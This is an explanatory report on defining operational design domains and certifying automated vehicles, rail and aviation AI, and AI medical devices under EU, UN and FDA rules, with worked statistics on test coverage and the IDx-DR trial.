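UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a Level 3 system drives on a motorway. The regulation itself sets the main limits. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The original version, in force from January 2021, limited the system to 60 km/h, which largely confined it to traffic jams. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. With the same braking force, a car needs about 4.7 times as much distance to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h, so the system has to detect obstacles much further ahead.

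The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to establish the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), and requires the system to recognise them. The regulation lists seven such conditions: rain or snow, time of day, light, fog or mist, road and lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. It sets no numerical limits for these, so one manufacturer could declare rain up to 2.5 mm/h and another up to 25 mm/h.

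Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that the manufacturer must justify its choice of operating conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), to the approval authority. It must also provide evidence that the vehicle meets the requirements in the actual places included in the ODD. The authority checks this evidence and conducts or witnesses some of the tests.

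A limit fixed by regulation makes cars easier to compare, and the authority doesn't have to argue over the limit for each car. But it holds back a manufacturer whose car can safely do more, at least until governments amend the rule. When the manufacturer chooses the limits, they can fit the car, but the authority needs enough expertise to notice what the wording leaves out.

The EU's rules for automated valet parking combine the two approaches. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h, and the manufacturer sets the actual maximum based on features of the car park, such as how narrow it is. The manufacturer also specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Several of the prescribed tests place this object near the car or in its path.

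A manufacturer whose sensors miss a crawling toddler could therefore specify a larger object and still pass those tests. The regulation also requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the authority can demand further tests. But to catch the problem, somebody at the authority would have to question the manufacturer's choice of object.

### Conditions nobody thought to list

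An omission from the ODD can carry over into all the work that depends on it. Developers use the ODD to design test environments and simulations and to check whether their datasets are broad enough. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* warns that if a condition is missing from the ODD, developers may never consider it, and it can then create a hazard that nobody anticipated.

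A restrictive default helps when the developer forgets to address a condition that is in the vocabulary, such as the gale. It doesn't help if the vocabulary has no attribute for the condition, because neither the developer nor the car will check for it. A restrictive default would have made no difference to the runway detector that failed on noisy images unless someone had thought to measure noise.

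ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, so it requires completeness only relative to a chosen vocabulary. Every listed attribute must be either inside or outside the ODD. A certifier can check this, but a complete file shows only that the developer classified every listed attribute. ISO lets developers add their own attributes if they justify them, so they can at least improve the list after an incident.

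### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. In January 2026, a team at the German Aerospace Center published a method that infers it afterwards from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each record as a point x, whose coordinates are measured conditions such as altitude and speed. Around every distinct point x_i known to be inside the ODD, the method places a smooth bump:

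$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The bump has height 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ_i sets its width, which the method calculates from the spacing of the data, giving isolated points narrower bumps. It then combines all N bumps into one score:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

A score near 1 means the conditions resemble recorded ones. The derived ODD consists of every x whose score reaches a threshold ζ. To choose ζ, the method sets aside some inside records and uses them to find a threshold that would wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar future records, such as 10%. If the data also include conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the most influential bumps until the score at each of those conditions is low enough.

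The team tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD was known. It used 622,110 recorded states for the part that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for the part that gives horizontal advice, then scored a million test points. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points the method placed inside the ODD were in fact inside it. Accepting every test point would have been correct for 79% of them in the vertical part and 74% in the horizontal part.

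The derived ODD was also much too small. At the threshold meant to exclude 10% of similar records, it included only 59% of the test points inside the true vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the true horizontal ODD. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true ODD. For a certifier, this is the better kind of error, since the system would not operate in some safe conditions but would rarely operate outside the true ODD.

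The team compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, which therefore fills in any hole. They removed a region from the vertical ODD and tested points from inside that region. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of them, and the new method 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% when the team gave it examples from the removed region as known exclusions. The method was less dependable when data were sparse. In a synthetic test with five variables and a fixed threshold, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most 3% with the default bump widths and by up to 59% with another setting.

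A larger difficulty is that the method finds conditions that occur often in the records, whether or not they are safe. If an aircraft regularly flies in dangerous conditions, the derived ODD will include them unless someone labels them as outside it. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside experts' exclusions.

The method also requires someone to choose which variables to record, so it helps more with finding overlooked combinations of values than overlooked variables. It could show that two familiar variables never take certain values together, which an expert might easily miss, but it could not show that camera noise matters from a log of only altitudes and speeds.

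### Versions for aviation and rail

Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD much as the automotive industry does, but applies it to any AI-based system and to the machine-learning component inside it. A component that processes images takes pixels as input, so its ODD can set limits on the images, including their noise, as well as on the outside world. An aviation ODD also needs to include how parameters constrain each other, since a suitable landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility.

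The German railway specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025, defines an ODD for an AI system or one of its features. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an ODD with a model that looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts set acceptable conditions for the image's brightness, limited its rotation to 30 degrees either way and allowed the part to be up to 5 millimetres out of position. Software could check limits like these before the model examines the photograph.

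Staying within such limits would not make the model reliable enough for the most critical railway functions. The strictest safety level allows each function fewer than one hazardous failure per 100 million hours, while developers of AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. These figures measure different things, but a system that misses one obstacle in a hundred would need something else to catch its mistakes. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write that railways currently use AI only in functions that are not safety-critical.

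## Testing a driving system across its declared conditions

After defining the ODD, a manufacturer has to show that the car drives safely throughout it. The evidence always covers only a sample of the conditions in the ODD, so how far an approval can be trusted depends on who picks the sample and what it can prove. In the EU, the manufacturer produces most of the evidence and a public authority checks part of it.

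### An approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426

Suppose the company whose robotaxis may drive on city streets in light rain applies for EU type approval. The European Commission's regulation covers fully automated vehicles that work within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. The robotaxis qualify because they stay within a predefined area.

In their 2025 guidance for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo and colleagues say the authority's job is to judge whether the company's evidence is correct and complete. A short information document describes the system and its ODD, and becomes part of the approval. A formal documentation package explains the design and the safety concept, and the authority must keep it available for at least ten years after production ends. The company keeps the most sensitive analysis but must let the authority inspect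 it, for instance at the company's engineering offices.

This confidential material includes the hazard analysis. Engineers must start from each hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian in the rain, and look for everything in the design that could cause it, from a wet lens to a late braking command. They must also start from the design and work out what would happen if a part such as the front camera failed. The analysis must also cover dangers that arise without any fault, such as the system misreading a situation, as well as foreseeable misuse, cyberattacks and a lost connection to the remote operator.

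The company then has to show that its cars pose no more risk than manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so good average results can't offset bad results in the rain. The company chooses the numerical targets. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, but Ciuffo and colleagues explained in their 2024 guidance that a company may use another measure if it can justify doing so.

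The authority makes spot checks rather than redoing this analysis. It checks that the safety argument is logical, that the company has built the safeguards into the car, and that the test plans are adequate and the company has completed them. An inspector might pick one hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden by spray from a lorry, and follow it from the analysis to the software and then to the test results.

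### The authority's own tests

Physical tests come next. The authority can delegate them to a technical service, an organisation it appoints for this work. On a track, the testers check selected functions and simulate failures by sending false signals to individual components. On public roads, they check the car's general behaviour and whether it obeys traffic rules. They must also examine difficult situations, such as objects that are hard to detect and the moment when the car reaches the edge of its ODD.

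The company declares the system's limits, but the authority chooses which combinations of conditions to test, such as speed, road curvature and obstacles. This makes it harder for a company to prepare its cars only for a few known tests. The company must also satisfy the authority that the car is safe in untested conditions within the declared limits.

The regulation lists tests that the authority "shall conduct or shall witness" at a minimum. Ciuffo and colleagues read this more loosely, as a list of tests that someone must carry out, usually the manufacturer, with the authority choosing which to run or watch. The authority must do some physical testing but decides how much. A company that wants to operate in several countries must provide evidence that its cars obey the traffic rules in all of them, but the authority needn't test in each one. This reading is practical, since few authorities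 would have the staff to run or witness every test, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "shall". Their guidance is voluntary, and the regulation prevails if the two conflict.

If the authority repeats only a small sample of the tests, it can easily miss bad evidence. Suppose the company submits 10,000 test results and 2% of them are wrong, perhaps because the track was drier than reported. If the authority repeats 30 tests chosen at random, it has only a 45% chance of picking at least one of the wrong results. It would have to repeat 149 for a 95% chance. It can improve its chances by choosing tests it has reason to doubt, but that takes inspectors who know where such systems tend to fail.

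The authority disregards any listed test scenario that falls outside the ODD, and it can add scenarios that fall within it. For example, the valet-parking tests that the European Commission added in March 2026 put an obstacle in up to eight places, several of them on or near ramps, and a system that parks only on level ground can skip the ramps. This is sensible because there is little point in failing a car for something it will never do, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to declare a narrower ODD.

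Simulation can supplement these tests, particularly for scenarios that would be difficult or dangerous to stage. For example, a company could simulate a child running out from between parked cars at a thousand slightly different moments. But it may not rely on simulation alone or use it in place of the listed physical tests. Before using a simulator for this purpose, the company must show that it is valid for the scenario in question by comparing its output with physical tests, and the authority must approve it. A simulator that predicts braking distances well on dry asphalt might still model the effect of rain on a laser sensor poorly.

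The EU also limits how many people a mistaken approval could affect. Driverless vehicles have reached the market through a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The Commission has begun to lift this limit, starting with valet parking, where speeds are very low.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. The two share a technical basis and differ mainly in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a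 template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's parties on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each signatory should start a process to bring some or all of the text into national law, or explain in writing why it can't. China has since published its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

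The two UN texts prescribe fewer tests than the EU regulation. A co-chair of the group that drafted them told the World Forum in March that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The safety management system is the company's processes for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents, and the company must have it audited. The safety case covers the particular driving system.

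The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This may be stricter than the EU regulation's comparison with manually driven vehicles, because ordinary traffic includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But while there are plenty of statistics on ordinary traffic, there are hardly any on drivers who are always competent and careful, so a manufacturer has to model such a driver before it can make the comparison.

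The safety case must also address coverage, meaning how much of the ODD the tests have exercised. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant clauses of Regulation 185, which require the manufacturer to explain how it selected scenarios to cover the ODD and its boundaries, and to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the duty sound demanding, but the quoted clauses are fairly specific. The assessor considers the results from simulation, track and road tests together, so one kind of testing can fill a gap left by another.

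According to the same page, a manufacturer can measure coverage of both the scenarios that go into a test and the behaviour that the car demonstrates. These can differ. For example, an engineer may plan a test in which a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, but the car may have already slowed for a parked van. The planned scenario then takes place without the car braking hard for the pedestrian.

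The EU regulation already requires "sufficient test coverage" of scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences, so Foretellix goes too far in calling Regulation 185 the first to require proof of ODD coverage. The EU regulation does, however, demand less explanation of how the manufacturer measured that coverage. Regulation 185 accepts testing on real roads as one of three kinds of evidence, so Foretellix's claim that miles driven are not evidence is also too strong. A mileage total is weak evidence mainly when nobody knows what conditions the car met.

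After reading the safety case, the assessor runs confirmatory tests to check whether the car behaves as the manufacturer claims. According to a European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor can choose these tests with the safety case's claims in mind. The tests may be virtual, and may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Under the EU regulation, by contrast, a listed scenario is left out if it falls outside the ODD. If the robotaxi company claims that its cars pull over when the rain gets too heavy, an assessor under Regulation 185 could test this by using sprinklers to simulate heavy rain.

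Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events to the authorities. The cars must also carry a device that records safety-relevant data. These duties give the authority a chance to correct an approval that rested on too little evidence, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

Officials are still working out how this testing will operate. In September 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement, and asked whether the section on assessment should stay unchanged (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a model gives engineers few separate parts to trace a hazard through and makes the cause of a crash harder to find. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal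 for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the World Forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027. By then Regulation 185 will probably have been in force for over a month.

### Covering combinations of conditions

The clauses that Foretellix quotes set no number for "reasonable" coverage, so manufacturers will have to propose one. The usual approach is to divide each attribute of the ODD into bands and count the combinations. If rainfall, light, speed, pedestrians and road layout are each divided into four bands, from the easiest conditions to the hardest that the ODD allows, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With ten attributes there would be more than a million.

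Engineers can reduce the number of tests by covering every combination of bands for each pair of attributes, instead of for all five attributes at once. Five attributes make ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of bands, so there are 160 to cover. Each test covers ten of these, one from each pair, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The grid below achieves this minimum. Each cell is one test, and its three digits give the bands for speed, pedestrians and road layout.

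| | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 1 | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| Rain 2 | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| Rain 3 | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |
| Rain 4 | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |

Every pairing of bands from two different attributes appears in exactly one test in the grid. The tests will therefore expose a failure that always occurs when two conditions coincide, such as the heaviest rain and the densest crowd, but they may miss one that needs a third condition. For example, the only test that combines the heaviest rain with the poorest light has pedestrians at band 3. If the car fails in those conditions only when the crowd is at its densest, it will pass all 16 tests, and the engineers will report 100% pairwise coverage.

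Covering every combination of bands for any three attributes requires at least 64 tests (4 × 4 × 4), and a well-chosen design needs no more. The original 16 tests cover only a quarter of these three-way combinations, and the 64 tests cover only one in sixteen of the combinations of all the attributes.

The ODD can complicate the design by ruling out some tests. The robotaxi company's ODD sets a lower speed limit in rain. This excludes the test in the bottom left corner, which combines the highest speed with the heaviest rain. If the engineers delete that test, they also lose the other pairs of conditions it covers, such as the heaviest rain in good light, so they have to find a permitted test that includes those pairs.

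### How many miles it would take

Counting combinations gives no estimate of how often the car will hurt someone. For that, a company could drive the cars and count the deaths. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Suppose the company wants to show that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the figure for ordinary American driving. At 95% confidence, it must drive so far that a car with a rate of 1.09 would have had only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

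$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

If one death occurs during the test, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 200 miles a day, would take two and a half years to cover 275 million miles. During that time the company couldn't change the software in any way that might affect the death rate. The EU's suggested figure of one death per 10 million hours is even harder to demonstrate. It would require about 30 million hours without a death, which would take the same fleet five and a half years at ten hours a day.

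These figures apply to the average over the whole ODD. A certifier who wants to know about heavy rain can count only the miles driven in heavy rain. If that is 2% of all driving, the company would need

$$\frac{275\ \text{million}}{0.02} = 13.75\ \text{billion miles}$$

of ordinary driving, or about 125 years with the same fleet. It could shorten this by sending the cars wherever it is raining hard, but they would still need 275 million miles in the rain. The comparison should really be with human drivers in heavy rain. If their death rate there is twice the average, the company needs half the distance. That would still be far too much to complete before an approval.

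Companies can get results sooner by counting events that are more common than deaths. If injury crashes are a hundred times as frequent, a company needs about a hundredth of the distance to show an equally large improvement over human drivers. Near misses are even more common. In October 2026, the European Commission told the UN group about a study of recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs). The researchers tested whether simple measurements could tell the crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832.

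That is a good start, but such measures may not carry over to automated cars. A robotaxi could keep a long distance from the car in front and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. The company would have to show that fewer near misses go with fewer serious crashes in its own fleet, which it can't do until some serious crashes have happened.

### What a coverage figure leaves out

A covered combination of conditions may still contain a failure. Engineers usually count a combination, or cell, as covered after a single test, but the cell for light rain, dusk and a few pedestrians includes many different scenes. If the car fails in a tenth of them, it has a 90% chance of passing one randomly chosen test. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate in a cell is below 10%, the engineers need 29 passes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That is 29,696 tests for all 1,024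 cells. To show a rate below 1%, they need 299 passes in each cell, or more than 306,000 in total. Simulation can supply this many tests, but only if the simulated scenes vary in the ways that affect how the car drives.

Coverage also leaves out any variable that the developer didn't list. If engineers have tested all 1,024 combinations and then realise that road construction matters too, adding it as an attribute with four bands raises the total to 4,096 and cuts their coverage from 100% to 25%. If they had overlooked construction, they would still report 100% coverage for the same car and the same test results.

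A company that divides rainfall into two bands will reach full coverage with fewer tests than one that uses eight, yet both can report the same percentage. Since Regulation 185 leaves the metrics and targets to the manufacturer, an authority shouldn't compare two companies' percentages without looking at how each drew its bands. It might also ask why they chose those bands. A boundary at 2.5 mm/h makes much more sense if the car's sensors begin to perform worse at that rate than if the company copied it from a weather service.

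### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

A plain coverage figure gives a rare snowstorm the same weight as a dry afternoon. Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions shows how misleading this can be in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026. He considers a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Both have covered all the categories, and neither has made a mistake. But Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see an accuracy of 90.7%.

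Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the ODD. If condition j makes up a share p_j of operation and the system's risk in that condition is r_j, its average risk inside the ODD is

$$r_{\text{in}} = \sum_j p_j\,r_j$$

The shares are hard to get. For the five attributes above, a full table would contain 1,024 probabilities, and hardly anyone could fill it in or keep it up to date. Wiesbrock asks only for the distribution of each attribute separately, which takes 15 independent numbers, plus rules for how attributes affect each other, such as higher temperatures in summer. An algorithm then works out a complete model, from which testers can draw test cases in realistic proportions. They can also calculate how many tests they need for a given target and confidence level. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, where the conditions include the weather, the track, signals and roads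 that cross the line.

The rules for combining conditions need as much scrutiny as the distributions of the individual conditions. If 10% of driving is in rain and 30% is in darkness, wet nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of driving, or 3% if rain and darkness are independent. Suppose the car mishandles 10% of difficult encounters on wet nights and 1% of those in all other conditions. Its average failure rate would be 1% with no wet nights, 1.27% if rain and darkness are independent, and 1.9% if all the rain falls at night. A certifier would want to see weather records, not just an engineer's estimate of how often it rains at night.

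Drawing tests in realistic proportions also leaves very few for rare conditions. If dense fog makes up 0.1% of driving, a thousand tests will include about one in fog. This hardly affects the average, but the certifier also needs to know whether the car is safe in fog. The company can test fog far more often than it occurs, then weight those results by fog's actual share of driving when it calculates the average. It still needs something like a coverage target to make sure it tests every dangerous condition enough.

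Weighting results by how often each condition occurs lets a company recalculate the average for a new city from results it already has. A car that mishandles 0.1% of encounters in the dry and 1% in rain would average 0.118% in a city where it rains 2% of the time and 0.235% in one where it rains 15% of the time. This works only if the car performs equally well under each listed condition in both cities. If the second city has tram tracks that become slippery in the rain, and the listed conditions don't include them, the true figure could be higher than 0.235%.

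## Writing and testing the indications of a medical device

Companies typically test diagnostic software on a few hundred patients at a handful of sites. Once a regulator authorises the software, clinics across the country can buy it, and some will have older patients, different equipment or less experienced staff than the study sites. A reviewer therefore has to compare the indications for use with the patients, staff and equipment in the company's study.

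### Intended use and indications for use

American device law distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose, such as analysing photographs of the retina for signs of disease. The indications for use are the condition the device detects or treats and the patients it is meant for. Two retinal programs can have the same intended use even if they are indicated for different age groups.

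To test diagnostic software properly, an engineer or doctor needs to know the condition, the patients, the user, the setting, the equipment that supplies the input, and the program's role in the decision. For the program that flags suspected bleeding in head scans, "bleeding" could include a faint old bleed as well as a fresh one that needs surgery, and the program may find one much more easily than the other. Children's brains look different from adults' on a scan. Emergency departments scan many people with injuries or sudden symptoms, so results from there may not hold for routine outpatient scans. A different scanner can produce a noisier image, and an inexperienced operator can position the patient badly.

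The program's role in the decision determines how much harm a mistake can do. If the program only moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, the radiologist will still read any scan it misses, but later. If it wrongly reports "no bleeding" and no doctor looks at the scan, the hospital may send the patient home.

The formal indications statement doesn't always contain all six. Companies often put the setting or the user's training in the instructions or warnings, where a buyer may not look.

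### How the FDA decides what a device is for

As with wellness products, the FDA doesn't have to accept a company's own description of a medical device. The federal rule, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the current text of the rule, allows the product's design or composition to be used as evidence of that intent, alongside the company's claims and sales practices.

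In *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), the law firm Sidley lists evidence that can establish a product's intended use, including directions to the sales force, internal documents and even claims the company never made to the public. Sidley describes the 2021 amendment, which added "design or composition" to the rule, as an expansion. The FDA maintains in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses" (Final Rule) Regulatory Impact Analysis* that the amendment only clarified its existing approach. Either way, a company that sells a head-scan program for adults but builds in a setting for infants has a design that contradicts its label.

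Under the rule, the FDA won't treat another use of an authorised device as intended solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way. But the FDA can consider that knowledge alongside other evidence, such as the company sending its sales staff to children's hospitals.

When a company asks the FDA to clear a new device as equivalent to an existing one, the statute requires the agency to determine the intended use from the labelling that the company proposes. A company could therefore propose a modest use that it can easily support while expecting customers to use the device for much more.

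Congress gave the FDA a partial remedy in 1997. When the agency clears a device for the use that the company has supported, it can require the labelling to include a statement about a use that the company left out. It must find that people are reasonably likely to use the device that way and that doing so could cause harm. It must first offer to consult the company, and must put its findings in writing. For the head-scan program, it might require a statement that nobody has established the program's accuracy in children. A hospital could still run the program on a child, but the labelling would warn its doctors.

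### The 510(k) and De Novo routes

Intended use also determines how a company gets its device authorised. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. It can often do this without a clinical trial.

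A company can add an age group or a new setting to the indications and still use the 510(k) route if it persuades the FDA that the change doesn't amount to a new intended use. The FDA looks at whether the change affects safety or effectiveness, so the outcome may depend on how much the new patients differ medically.

A company whose device has no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) describes as a path for novel devices. The route is for devices with low to moderate risk, while the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The applicant has to show that its device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA then creates a new category with requirements called special controls, and later companies can cite the first device as their predicate.

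Few AI companies now take the De Novo route. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 of them through 510(k).

### Intended purpose in EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses the term "intended purpose" for roughly what American law divides between "intended use" and "indications". Article 2(12) defines it by what the manufacturer writes on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation (its assessment of the clinical evidence). Where relevant, the instructions must specify the indications, patients and intended users.

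Including the clinical evaluation in the definition makes it harder for a company to test a device for one purpose and advertise it for another. The regulation also forbids advertising that suggests uses outside the purpose the manufacturer assessed. But the definition lists only the manufacturer's material, whereas the American rule also lets the FDA consider the product's design and how the company distributes it.

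A device's intended purpose helps determine its risk class, and so how closely a notified body examines it. The EU has no direct counterpart to 510(k) clearance. A manufacturer may use clinical data from an equivalent device, but it must still show that the evidence is sufficient for its own device's intended purpose.

### IDx-DR: the indication and the trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, through the De Novo route. The disease damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

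A staff member at an ordinary clinic takes two photographs of each eye. If the program detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient returns in a year. The program may also report that the photographs are too poor to judge.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices in the first seven months of 2017. After the program gave its result, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each patient's eyes and a scan that measures swelling in the retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the program's result. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away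 from it until the data were final.

The table lists the main phrases of the 2018 indication beside what the trial tested. The indication's wording comes from Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces it from the FDA's decision summary.

| Phrase in the indication | What the trial tested | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| "for use by health care providers" | Practice staff who had never photographed eyes, after four hours of training | Staff without that training |
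| "automatically detect" | The program's result alone, against the expert grading | Whether patients followed up a referral, or kept their sight |
| "more than mild diabetic retinopathy" | It detected 173 of 198 cases (87.4% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of 621 people without it (89.5% specificity) | Accuracy for other eye diseases |
| "adults diagnosed with diabetes" | People aged 22 to 84, with a median age of 59 | Anyone under 22 |
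| "not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy" | People with no such diagnosis and no visual symptoms | Undiagnosed people with blurred vision or floaters |
| "Topcon NW400" | This camera at every site | Every other camera |

The indication statement didn't mention the setting, but the labelling limited use to primary care clinics and to patients with stable vision and no symptoms. A person with blurred vision and no earlier diagnosis would have met the indication as written, although the trial had excluded such people.

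### How much the trial could prove

After a statistical adjustment, the trial's estimate of sensitivity was 87.2%, above the target of 85%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could easily have been below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and it did. The adjusted estimate of specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5% and a floor of 77.5%.

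These figures also leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial, 40 because they had no usable expert grading and 33 because their photographs were too poor for the program to give a result. Ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If they count as missed, the program detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83.2%. The labelling says to retest or refer such patients, so they shouldn't count as missed in a clinic that follows it, but not every clinic will. The trial's own worst-case calculation, in which every missing expert grading goes against the program, puts sensitivity at 80.7%.

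The alternative was also imperfect. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same standard. Many patients with diabetes weren't getting examined at all.

The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to catch a missed case. That depends on the disease changing enough to be visible by then. In a separate test of 24 people, each examined ten times by different operators on two NW400 cameras, the program gave 23 of them the same answer every time. This consistency is good, but it suggests that an immediate repeat examination would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

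The trial found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or sex on sensitivity, but it had very little data on some groups. The analysis included only 12 people recorded as Asian and three as American Indian or Alaska Native. If about a quarter of the Asian participants had the disease, as in the whole group, the estimate of sensitivity for them would be based on three people.

The program sometimes flagged eyes with signs of other diseases, but not reliably. It flagged five of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The labelling warned doctors not to rely on it for glaucoma, and the special controls require every later device of this type to carry a similar warning about other diseases.

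### The indications now

IDx is now Digital Diagnostics, and the program is called LumineticsCore. The company's *Indications for Use* now specifies adults "22 years of age or older", which clearly excludes 18-year-olds. The company also lists visual symptoms and certain previous eye treatments as reasons not to use the program, in line with the trial's exclusions, and adds pregnancy, which the trial's published criteria don't mention.

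Otherwise the indication has barely changed, and it still names only the Topcon NW400. When Digital Diagnostics announced a partnership with Baxter, which makes a handheld retinal camera, it said it expected FDA clearance for that camera by early 2023. The current indications don't include the Baxter camera.

Competitors have obtained broader indications. An indication for EyeArt published by the FDA names three cameras and covers vision-threatening retinopathy as a separate result. AEYE Health obtained clearance first for a tabletop camera and later for a handheld one that staff can take to a patient's home, according to Retinal Physician's *Portable Device Cleared for DR Screening and Diagnosis*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE's program in more than 1,200 patients.

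Digital Diagnostics has updated its software through the 510(k) route, using its own earlier version as the predicate. For version 2.3, cleared in June 2022, it replaced the part that judges image quality and ran the new version on images from the 2017 trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives the results for 850 participants. Sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%, while the share of people who got a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%.

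Testing both versions on the same images makes the comparison fair and saves the cost of another trial. But it can't show whether the program still performs as well on the patients clinics were screening in 2022.

### The evidence behind other AI devices

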